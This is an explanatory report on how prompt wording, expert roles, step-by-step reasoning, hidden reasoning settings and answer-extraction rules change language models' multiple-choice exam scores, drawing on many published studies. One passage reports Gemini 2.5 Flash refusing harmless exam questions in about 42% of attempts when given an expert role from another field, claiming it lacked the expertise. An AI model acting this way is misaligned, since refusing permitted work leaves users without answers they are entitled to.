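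The largest gain came from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA. It scored 20.9% on the bare question, 23.2% with the step-by-step instruction and 67.3% with both the instruction and a role. Random guessing on five options gives 20%. Without any role, the same model solved 86% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, a test that has no answer options. A model with those skills is unlikely to have been only guessing on AQuA. The scoring program, which could fall back on the first capital letter from A to E in a reply, probably misread the model's answers until the role changed their format. Gemma's scores on a reading test with four options follow a similar pattern, rising from 23.7% on the bare question to 84.0% with a role that the model had chosen for itself.

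Smaller gains could be due to chance, because Khan and colleagues report only the best role and wording for each model and test. For most models they tried two roles from a fixed list, each in three positions in the prompt, giving six role prompts to compare with two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the six role prompts would score highest in three cases out of four. In the study, role prompts beat both baselines in about two-thirds of cases.

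The same selection also inflates the measured gain. Suppose six prompts have the same true accuracy and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the six will score about 2.5 points above the true value on average. GPT-4o-mini was tested with all eight roles in all three positions, and under the same assumptions the best of those 24 prompts would score about 3.9 points too high on average. A fair test would choose the role on one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

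Khan and colleagues also tried roles with no obvious use in an exam. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.7% on AQuA with its best expert role, 76.8% as a comedian, 79.5% as a politician and 20.1% as a poet. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% as a poet, far below chance, so the scoring program probably failed to find its answers in the verse.

In a better-designed study, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found smaller gains. They tested nine open-weight models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions divided into 27 tasks. Expert roles improved the score or made no statistically significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. Simple expert roles of the kind most people write, such as "You are an expert in biology", had a positive average effect that was too small to distinguish from zero.

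Roles tailored to the individual question did better. A language model read each question and proposed an expert at one of three levels of specificity, for example in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation. The two narrower levels brought significant gains on average, and Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks with experts of the middle level. With the narrowest experts, however, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many. The average gains may come from the information these roles contain about the question. For example, telling a model that it is an expert in the properties of the ceiling function also tells it which piece of mathematics to use. A tester could give the same hint without mentioning an expert.

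The same experiment shows that irrelevant details can easily affect a score. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, with no other role. The worst of these descriptions lowered accuracy by almost 30 points on some tasks. Reporting only the worst of twelve names exaggerates the usual effect, as does reporting only the best of six roles. However, names and colours also lowered scores significantly on average. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters.

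### Do expert roles damage recall?

Hu and colleagues argue that expert roles make models worse at recalling facts. On MMLU, a role of a few words, such as "You are a STEM expert", lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a description of about 150 tokens lowered it to 66.3%. They suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling what it learned earlier, while being trained to predict text.

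Their detailed results give reasons for doubt. MMLU's subjects fall into four areas, and Hu and colleagues had a matching expert for only two of them, a STEM expert and a humanities scholar. For the social sciences and the remaining subjects they used a description of a helpful assistant. In the final comparison of methods, Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly the same with the STEM expert and the humanities scholar as it did without them. It lost 4.6 points in the social sciences and 5.7 in the remaining subjects, where it had no expert role. (An earlier comparison in the same paper shows losses in all four areas.)

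Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy with the two expert personas, 13.8 points with the STEM expert and 14.5 with the humanities scholar. But in the social sciences, the helpful assistant persona lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Losing knowledge can't push a score below chance. Hu and colleagues counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Hua and colleagues showed on ARC-Challenge that this method can produce huge swings in scores when a new prompt changes how the model would begin its reply. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge is therefore probably a change in how the model would format its answer.

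The same doubt applies to a large drop on medical questions. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) put 200 medical licensing questions to small models in five prompt styles, one of which cast the model as a practising physician. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 26.5% with the physician prompt. It scored 48.0% when given only the question and options (43 more correct answers) and 44.5% with the original wording (36 more).

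Hariprasad limited replies to ten tokens and took the first standalone letter from A to D as the answer. A reply that began by discussing the patient would be cut off before naming an option, and one that began with the word "A" could count as choosing option A. Across all five styles, 10.5% of Phi-3's replies (about 105 out of 1,000) contained no usable letter.

If those 105 unreadable replies were spread evenly over the styles, they would explain none of the difference. If they all came from the physician role, only 95 of its 200 replies would have been readable, and the 53 correct ones would make its accuracy 56%, higher than any other style's. Hariprasad notes that Phi-3's failures seem to depend on the style of the prompt. The physician role's score is also so close to the 25% chance level that it looks more like a formatting failure than a loss of medical knowledge. Counting the unreadable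 replies for each style would largely show whether they caused the difference, and so would allowing longer replies.

Other models' scores changed less. Compared with the original wording, the physician role lowered Mistral 7B's score on the same questions by 11.5 points, Gemma 2's by four points and Llama 3.2's by half a point. Hariprasad concludes that role-play prompts consistently reduced accuracy, but Llama 3.2's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 65.0% on a test about the findings of medical papers.

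### What roles do change

Roles have clearer effects on how a model writes. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them. A plain expert role raised the average score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the average for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The average for accuracy was 4.05 with or without the role.

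More specific roles, chosen to suit each question, strengthened both effects. Depth rose to 3.92 and clarity fell to 4.55, though multiple-choice exams score neither. Accuracy slipped to 4.01. The answers became longer, with more technical terms, recommendations and caveats. They scored slightly better than answers without a role when the user wanted advice, such as what to do about chest pain, and slightly worse when the user wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation. The gain in depth is less certain than the loss of clarity, because a judge model may give higher depth scores for length and jargon alone.

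Roles can also make models more cautious. Hu and colleagues gave a model the role of "safety monitor" and tested it on prompts written to trick models into producing harmful text. It refused 70.9% of the prompts, compared with 53.2% without the role.

A role can lead a model to refuse harmless exam questions. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from outside a question's field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Its parameters were the same as in the baseline, which had no such role. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses 42% of the time can't score more than 58%. A tester who uses one role for an exam that covers several fields should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

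## Answer-only and explained responses

A tester can ask for the option letter alone or for an explanation followed by the letter. Explaining first has raised scores on calculation questions by far more than role descriptions usually do. It has often made little difference on questions that only need a fact, and some small models have scored lower on these when asked to explain. The effect also depends on whether the model would have reasoned anyway, visibly or not.

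### How writing can help a model answer

Another question from the exam with the neutron question concerns a radioactive isotope inside the body. Its physical half-life, which reflects decay alone, is 6 hours. Its effective half-life, which reflects both decay and excretion, is 2 hours. The question asks for the biological half-life, which reflects excretion alone, and offers 12, 8, 4 and 3 hours. The formula is

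1/T_effective = 1/T_physical + 1/T_biological

so the answer is 1 / (1/2 − 1/6), or 3 hours.

A language model calculates each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of processing layers. If it has to give the letter straight away, it must recall the formula, subtract the fractions, invert the result and match it to an option before it writes anything. If it explains first, it can spread this work over many tokens, because each step it writes becomes part of the text it uses to calculate the next tokens. After writing the formula, it only has to fill in the numbers, and after writing "3 hours", it only has to find the matching option. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics*, Holmes, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to explain before answering, and its response followed this order.

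Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought, and have proved that they extend what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do some calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the number of steps has to grow with the length of the problem, and the steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of that length. These proofs concern what a network could do with the right parameters, and a particular model may do much worse.

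Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model uses the numbers it writes down. They trained a small model to multiply. Without written steps, it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on longer ones. With written steps, it was nearly perfect. They then changed a number partway through its working. To multiply 8493 by 7, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21 and carries 2. When they changed the 2 to a 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as a person who carried 4 would. A model trained on working that contained only numbers and symbols did about as well as one whose working also included words.

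Models don't always use what they have written. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry by 1 in a multiplication, the model often copied the original number instead. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on the physics exam. Asked about a source with an activity of 10 curies, it correctly converted this to 370 gigabecquerels but then chose the option that gave 37.

An explanation can also lead a model away from the right answer. Suppose a share s of a model's explanations are sound. If it picks the key with probability h after a sound explanation and m after a flawed one, then

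P(correct) = s·h + (1 − s)·m

In an invented example, a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time when it gives only the letter. When it explains first, it answers correctly 98% of the time after a sound explanation and 10% of the time after an unsound one. Explaining first therefore raises its accuracy to 89% if 90% of its explanations are sound, but lowers it to 45% if only 40% are.

The order of the steps in an explanation seems to matter less once they are written. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write an explanation and gave it to another that only chose the option. Over 1,500 examples, accuracy was 49.9% without an explanation and 84.2% with one. Shuffling the sentences lowered it only to 83.5%, and shuffling every word lowered it to 69.6%. Removing sentences that announced the answer made little difference, while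 Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. The choosing model therefore used the explanation's content, but not mainly as a sequence of steps. The experiment doesn't show whether order matters during the writing, because the first model had already worked through the problem in order.

The extra tokens sometimes help even when they are meaningless. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that transformers with suitable training did better on certain problems when a row of dots came before the answer. The dots gave the network more computation but contained no readable reasoning.

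### When the letter comes first

Some prompts ask for the letter first and the reasons afterwards. The model picks the letter before it writes the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the choice. The request for an explanation might, because it is part of the prompt. If the explanation ends in a different letter, the mark depends on which letter the extraction rule takes.

This argument applies to models that write from left to right, as nearly all the models tested on these exams do. Diffusion language models instead fill in different parts of a text over several rounds. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that such a model can settle on its final answer before it finishes the reasoning that appears above it.

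Answering before reasoning sometimes works better. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that chooses between statements about an image. Its designers put the answer first so that the model's text about a wrong statement couldn't influence the choice. On 500 test items, a 7-billion-parameter version got 9.2% wrong when it reasoned first and 5.0% wrong when it answered first. Answering first corrected 29 errors and introduced eight.

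### Four conditions that studies confuse

A comparison "with and without reasoning" can refer to several different pairs of conditions.

| Condition | What the tester does | Where the model can reason before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer-only | Asks for the letter and nothing else | In hidden reasoning, if it has any |
| No instruction | Sends the question without mentioning an explanation | In hidden reasoning, and in the reply if it explains by default |
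| Explanation requested | Asks for reasoning before the letter | In hidden reasoning and in the reply |
| Hidden reasoning switched on or off | Changes a software setting and leaves the prompt alone | With the setting off, only in the reply, if the prompt allows it |

Hidden reasoning can be switched on or off in the software with any of the three kinds of prompt, so a model with it switched off may still write a long explanation before giving its answer. Many models also explain their answers without being asked, so requesting an explanation usually raises scores less over no instruction than over an answer-only prompt.

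A model's reasoning setting doesn't always give the tester control over how much it reasons. When Ovcharov tested models on the Ukrainian judges' exam, GPT-5.6's reasoning couldn't be switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.6's could be switched on, but with an allowance of 2,000 tokens per question, the model used only 59 output tokens. An instruction in the prompt to reason increased its output much more, from 4 tokens to 619. Token counts are therefore a better guide to how much a model reasoned than the name of the setting. Switching reasoning on also changed the temperature, because Anthropic's software doesn't allow a temperature of 0 when reasoning is on.

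### The radiation oncology physics exam

Holmes and colleagues wanted an exam that models couldn't have seen in training, in a field with little preparation material online. Only 162 medical graduates applied for training posts in radiation oncology in 2022, while 128,893 people took the US law school admission test. An experienced medical physicist wrote 100 new questions based on the recommended curriculum for trainee doctors. Seventeen need a calculation, and the rest cover topics such as equipment, imaging, treatment planning and safety.

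GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard each took the exam five times, and the open model BLOOMZ took it once. Nine medical physicists, some still in training, and six people with advanced degrees in engineering or computing also took it. The human test-takers had three hours and a basic calculator, but no books. The models received the questions in batches, usually of 20. Every batch repeated the instruction because the models otherwise tended to stop following it.

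Holmes and colleagues asked for only the answers in all five runs, but they changed the prompt's wording each time so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrasing.

| Run | Introduction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A research group wants to study ChatGPT's answers on this topic | Give the correct answer without justification |
| 2 | The user wants to evaluate the model's knowledge | Give only the question label and the letter |
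| 3 | The model should answer like a trainee preparing for board exams | Give only the correct answer and don't explain it |
| 4 | The user's group has written questions to test the model's understanding | Report only the question label and the answer |
| 5 | The user will ask some multiple-choice questions | Respond only with the correct letter |

GPT-4 got 67 questions right in all five runs, 14 wrong in all five, and the other 19 right in some runs and wrong in others. Its average score was higher than the medical physicists' average, although the physicists did better on the calculations.

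Holmes and colleagues then repeated the first run but asked for an explanation followed by the answer letter. GPT-4's score rose by five percentage points and was higher than in any of the answer-only runs. It improved most on the calculations and on brachytherapy, which treats tumours with radioactive sources placed inside the body.

The gains came where the mechanism predicts them, but a single explained run is weak evidence of their size. Even if the new instruction gained five marks and lost none, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If it also lost some marks, a net gain of five would be even weaker evidence. Explaining made a much bigger difference on a version of the exam where the correct answer was always "None of the above", with GPT-4's score on the calculations rising from zero to 65%. Wang and colleagues also found that explaining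 helped three newer models on that version.

### Calculation and recall

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between direct and step-by-step answers from 110 papers. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects through a series of moves), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, the average score was 56.1 without the steps and 56.8 with them.

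They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, they split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Up to 95% of the total gain from step-by-step answers came from the group with an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, but it can be applied to all 57 subjects without classifying the questions by hand.

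Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work writing out the steps helps with. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short computer program, and then reach the answer in different ways. Answering directly from the plan brought only part of the gain in most cases. Working through the plan step by step did better, and running the program with ordinary software usually did better still. The written steps thus act largely as a substitute for a calculator. This is relevant to the physics exam, where the human candidates had calculators and GPT-4 had to do its arithmetic in text.

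An exam's overall gain therefore depends on its mix of questions. If explaining adds 20 points on calculations and nothing elsewhere, an exam with 17 calculations in 100 questions gains 3.4 points. Medical exams mostly test recall and the interpretation of cases, so their gains tend to be small. On the medical exam questions in *PersianMedQA* (2025), step-by-step prompts raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 2%, with the largest gains on clinical case questions. Two smaller models gained almost nothing.

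### Higher averages, less reliable answers

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and a third gave no instruction and no required format.

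Among the five models without hidden reasoning, step-by-step prompts generally led to higher average scores than direct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained the least, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

The results were different when Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. Sonnet still gained 10.1 points, or 20 questions, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three models scored lower, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points, or 34 questions.

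Both results are possible because a small loss of reliability has a large effect over 25 attempts. If a model answers correctly with probability p each time, it gets all 25 right with probability p²⁵, which is 100% when p is 1, 78% when p is 0.99 and only 28% when p is 0.95. Suppose explaining lowers the success rate on an easy question from 100% to 95% and raises it on a hard one from 20% to 50%. The average rises from 60% to 72.5%, but the model will now probably miss the easy question at least once in 25 attempts.

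With no instruction, the models usually wrote a short explanation before answering. The direct prompt prevented this, so many of the 13 points by which the step-by-step prompt outscored it come from forbidding an explanation.

The step-by-step prompt had much less effect on the three reasoning models. The average score rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini got right on every one of 25 attempts also fell by 26. The prompt made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer, although they already reasoned before replying.

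### Switching hidden reasoning off

Ku's experiments on the law school admission test show the difference between limiting a model's reply and limiting its reasoning. Besides a minimal prompt and a letter-only one, Ku used a structured prompt that cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and told it to identify the premises and conclusion, rule out each wrong option with reasons and then confirm its choice. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also ran the exam with hidden reasoning switched off. These are their scores on 1,037 questions:

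| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Expert role and structured reasoning | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Letter only | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Hidden reasoning switched off | 95.5% | 95.4% |

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, but switching off hidden reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. These results are consistent because hidden reasoning stayed on under all three prompts. The letter-only prompt shortened only the visible reply, and the structured prompt asked for reasoning the model would have done anyway.

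The formula for comparing two prompts also gives the effect of hidden reasoning:

net effect = (gained − lost) / total

GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with hidden reasoning and 3 only without it, a net gain of (38 − 3) / 1,037, or 3.4 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4, the net gain was (33 − 7) / 1,037, or 2.5 points. These gains are small because both models were close to a perfect score even without reasoning, but reasoning cut each model's errors by more than half, from 47 to 12 for GPT-5 and from 48 to 22 for Claude.

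Claude's improvement came almost entirely from the logical reasoning questions, where it gained 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 on reading comprehension. GPT-5 gained 3.8 points on logical reasoning and 2.7 on reading comprehension. On the official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 missed four questions with reasoning off that it had answered correctly with reasoning on, and Claude missed six. Neither model answered any question correctly only with reasoning off.

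Even these figures may understate how much reasoning contributes, because both models may still have explained their answers in their replies when hidden reasoning was off. Ku probably used the minimal prompt for those runs, which allows explanations, since the overall scores with reasoning on are the same as those under that prompt. Ku doesn't report results for a letter-only prompt with hidden reasoning off, which would have removed both kinds of reasoning.

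Newer models can gain more from hidden reasoning on tasks where they have more room to improve. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort astronomical observations into five classes. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5 each scored 7 to 12 points higher with hidden reasoning than without. But hidden reasoning can lower scores on simple tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt contained one worked example.

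### A graduate economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) compared prompts ending with "Provide a complete explanation." with prompts that had no such instruction. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate microeconomics problems, five times for each version of the prompt. Half of the prompts also contained an irrelevant passage, which was the main subject of the study.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points (standard error 1.6), and by 6.9 points on problems without the irrelevant passage. The average cost of a correct answer rose from 2.8 to 3.1 US cents.

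The models had to produce a number, a set of numbers, a category or a formula, which another model compared with the correct answer. Most of the problems take several steps of algebra or arithmetic, and writing out the steps helps most with this kind of work. Without answer options, a model also can't check its result against a list or fall back on a one-in-four guess. The 6.2 points therefore don't predict the gain on a multiple-choice exam.

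The comparison also understates the difference between explaining and not explaining. Models explained 58.3% of their answers without being asked and 92.8% when asked, so the request added an explanation to about a third of the responses. If the overall gain of 6.2 points came only from these added explanations, accuracy on those responses would have risen by about 18 points (6.2 / 0.345). The true figure is probably lower, because the request may also have improved explanations that models would have written anyway. Seventeen of the 38 models generated hidden reasoning by default, whether or not they were asked to explain.

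### When explaining lowers the score

Step-by-step prompts lowered the scores of 82 of 95 models in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025). The tasks involved understanding clinical text, which often requires finding information rather than calculating. The losses were smaller for more capable models and larger when the reasoning was longer. Longer reasoning may cause errors, but models may also write more about the cases they find hardest.

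Asking a model to reason step by step can raise its score on one test and lower it on another. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three tests. Step-by-step prompts greatly raised all three models' scores on GSM8K, where they had to work out a number, but lowered all their scores on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions. On AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra questions, some models improved and others got worse.

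In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared individual answers from MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table shows the results of applying the net-effect formula to their counts and to the two earlier experiments with reported gains and losses.

| Model and change | Gained | Lost | Total | Net effect |
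|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, hidden reasoning on instead of off | 38 | 3 | 1,037 | +3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4, hidden reasoning on instead of off | 33 | 7 | 1,037 | +2.5 points |
| Image model, reasons first instead of answer first | 8 | 29 | 500 | −4.2 points |
| MedGemma-4B, step by step instead of letter only | 512 | 750 | 4,183 | −5.7 points |

The step-by-step prompt changed the mark on 30% of MedGemma's answers, so the loss of 5.7 points is the difference between two much larger effects. (The paper's figures don't fully agree. It gives the two scores as 47.6% and 41.9%, while its counts of individual answers imply 54.1% and 48.4%. The difference is 5.7 points either way.)

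On a question about which drug treats acute gout, MedGemma correctly chose colchicine when it gave only a letter. When it reasoned step by step, it first wrote that allopurinol is for long-term prevention and that colchicine works for acute attacks. It then discussed colchicine's side effects, which weren't part of the question, and chose allopurinol, which Sadanandan and Behzadan describe as contraindicated during an acute attack. They suggest that the model had learned patterns of medical reasoning in training, and that writing out the steps replaced these with something less reliable.

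Some of the 750 losses may be scoring errors. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited replies to 256 tokens and took the first valid letter as the answer. In one example they print, the model discussed the options in turn, beginning with "A) Tuberculosis", and reached the limit before it got to the right answer, D, so the program recorded an A. MedGemma's recorded answer was A on 52.3% of questions with the step-by-step prompt and 45.9% with the letter-only prompt, although A was correct on only 32.2%. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the program failed to find a letter in only about 2% of the step-by-step replies, but that figure wouldn't include replies cut off while discussing option A, because they still contain a letter.

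## Reading the answer out of the response

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the small model Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 arithmetic problems of GSM8K, then scored the same replies with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%. Accepting only a number that followed an agreed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end. It gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked a number from the middle of the working. The extraction rule can change the score on a multiple-choice exam just as much, even though there are only a few letters to look for.

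### One response, four readings

Suppose the options of the neutron question have capital letters, from A for neutrons to D for positrons, and a model replies: "An electric field accelerates only particles that carry a charge. Neutrons carry none, so the correct choice is (A). The field would accelerate protons (B), electrons (C) and positrons (D)." A physicist would mark this correct. Four common extraction methods give four different results. (The reply and its probabilities are invented.)

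| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | Compares how likely A, B, C and D were as the first token of the reply | C |
| Fixed pattern | Searches for "The answer is" followed by a letter | No answer |
| Last letter | Takes the last option letter that stands on its own | D |
| Model reader | Asks a second language model which option the reply chose | A |

Comparing letter probabilities selects an answer without using the text the model wrote. At the start of its reply, this model gave "An" a probability of 90%, C 0.4%, A 0.3%, and B and D less. The comparison selects C, although the model was very unlikely to start with any of the four answer letters.

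The fixed pattern fails because it matches only "The answer is", and the reply uses "the correct choice is" instead. The last-letter rule returns D because the reply ends with the rejected options. A tester could add the missing phrase to the pattern, but another model may write "neutrons" without a letter.

### Letter probabilities and written answers

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters suited GPT-3, because a letter was the natural continuation of a prompt ending in "Answer:". Chat models often begin with "Sure" or a full sentence instead.

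In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models, comparing the likeliest letter at the start of each reply with the option the model went on to choose in writing. On MMLU, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. The model scored 34.9% by letter probabilities and 41.0% by its written answers. These scores differ by much less than 51.4 points because two different answers can both be wrong. The larger Llama2-70b-Chat had a mismatch of 13.2% and scores of 53.9% and 55.6%.

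Letter probabilities can also hide a refusal. Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer any of MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, so it scored zero on them when graded on its written replies. The probability method still selected the most likely letter for each question.

The gap was wider for Gemma-7b, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Look at the Text*. It scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Reading the probabilities at that token made its choices slightly more stable when the question's wording changed, but still less stable than the written answers.

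Verma found that scoring by letter probabilities still works on a newer model if the prompt leads straight to a letter. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% by its written answers and 75.8% by letter probabilities after a plain prompt with five worked examples. When the prompt used the model's chat format, the probability method gave 21.1%, which is below chance. The same error lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score.

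### Patterns and model readers

Reasoning models write long responses in varied styles, which makes patterns harder to design. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, scored five open reasoning models with five pattern rules. On MMLU, a strict pattern put Qwen3-8B ahead of its larger relatives with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A broader version of the same pattern put the 14-billion model first. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B's score depended heavily on the rule:

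| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Strict "answer is" pattern | 15.3% |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8% |
| Broader "answer is" pattern | 68.4% |
| Rule built into a widely used testing toolkit | 72.1% |
| Model names its option again | 77.0% |

In one response, the last-letter rule read the C in a unit of measurement as option C. This problem can arise often in physics exams, since C also stands for coulombs and A for amperes. Jo and colleagues also warn about questions that ask for the incorrect option. A program that searches for the word "correct" may pick up a true statement that the model ruled out as the answer.

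The last row of the table shows their own method. They give the model its original prompt and its full response, add "Answer:" and let it name an option with reasoning switched off. On MMLU, the resulting scores ranked the three Qwen3 models by size, which is plausible but doesn't prove that the method extracts answers correctly. Better evidence comes from a check by hand of 300 responses on which the new method and the best pattern disagreed. Human readers sided with the new method far more often.

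However, a model asked to name the chosen option may solve the question itself instead of just reading the answer. When Jo and colleagues passed R1-Llama-8B's responses to other models for this last step, its MMLU score ranged from 67.5% with a small Gemma model to 72.5% with Qwen3-8B. Some of that difference may come from better reading, and some from the stronger model solving questions itself. This is most likely to happen when the reasoning breaks off before a conclusion, as it did in 2.8% to 6.8% of the responses.

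*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, 2025) compared three ways of reading out an answer with human judgements, using eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The methods were comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, matching text patterns, and having a language model read the reply. The first two, the traditional methods, often underestimated the models' performance. Using a language model came closer to the human judgements, but it missed contradictions within replies and sometimes produced its own answer to the question instead of reporting the one in the reply.

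In *Look at the Text*, the reader received the response and the options without the stem, so it couldn't easily solve the question itself. It could also report a refusal, an "I don't know" or a claim that no option was correct. After training on 2,000 labelled responses, it read more than 99% of the test responses correctly. Without such training, a small model can read responses poorly. On replies to opinion surveys, *My Answer is C* reports 35% accuracy for a Mistral-7b not trained for the task, 55% for pattern matching and 99% for the same model after training.

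### How extraction biases a comparison of prompts

Extraction errors would matter less in a comparison if they affected every prompt equally. Suppose a model gives 100 explained responses, of which 80 choose the key, but the program can't read six of those 80. The reported score is 74%. With an answer-only prompt, the same model chooses the key 76 times and the program reads every reply. Explaining has raised accuracy by four points, but the tester reports that it lowered accuracy by two. If the program never credits a wrong reply, then

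reported difference = true difference − difference in the share of correct but unreadable replies

or, here, 4 − (6 − 0) = −2 points.

In Molfese's results, when a fixed pattern was used to extract the answers, free explanations scored 57.6% and replies in a prescribed format scored 57.7%, so explaining seemed to make no difference. When a model extracted the answers instead, the scores were 60.3% and 58.0%. The pattern had found no answer in 8.2% of the free explanations and 0.6% of the formatted replies.

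Extracting the answer can fail in more ways when the response includes an explanation. Explained responses name several options, may reach the length limit, and sometimes end without the line that the program expects. Answer-only prompts can also fail, because the model may repeat an option's text without its letter, or reason anyway and reach the length limit the tester set for one-letter replies.

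How often a program fails to read the answer depends on the exam as well as the prompt. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program couldn't read 0.1% of Llama-3 8B's replies on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, 16.1% on MMLU-Pro and 25.2% on GPQA. A program that reads nearly every reply on an easy exam may therefore miss many on a hard one.

In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, a program extracted the answers from the models' replies. On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, it could extract an answer from 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary replies, and the share was 38.7 percentage points higher for the shorter replies. Brevity therefore seemed to improve the model's knowledge, but much of the gain came from answers being easier to extract. As a sensible safeguard, the study does not report a gain from compression where the program could extract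 answers from fewer than 95% of the ordinary replies. That rule affected 45 of 80 combinations of model, exam and condition.

Three small models scored lower on ARC-Challenge when they reasoned step by step, and the cause may be similar. Vera counted every unreadable reply as wrong, and lists ambiguous extraction as a possible explanation, along with real mistakes from reasoning too long.

### Refusals, cut-off responses and failed calls

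Some responses contain no answer. Suppose a model gets 74 of 100 questions right and 16 wrong, and gives no answer to the other ten. Counting the ten as wrong gives a score of 74%. Dropping them gives 74 out of 90, or 82%. If the tester reruns them and seven turn out right, the score is 81%. Without a rerun, the tester knows only that the score would have been between 74% and 84% if the model had answered every question.

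How a missing answer should be scored depends on what caused it. Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, counts a reply in the wrong format as the model's failure and scores it zero. An empty reply or a detected refusal also scores zero, under a separate label. A failed call to the model's provider counts as an error in the test. By default Inspect stops the run at the first such error, but the tester can have it retry the question or continue without it. If a grading model returns no readable verdict, the software leaves that question out of the score. In the documentation's example, four questions produce one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 50%, which doesn't show that only two of the four questions were counted.

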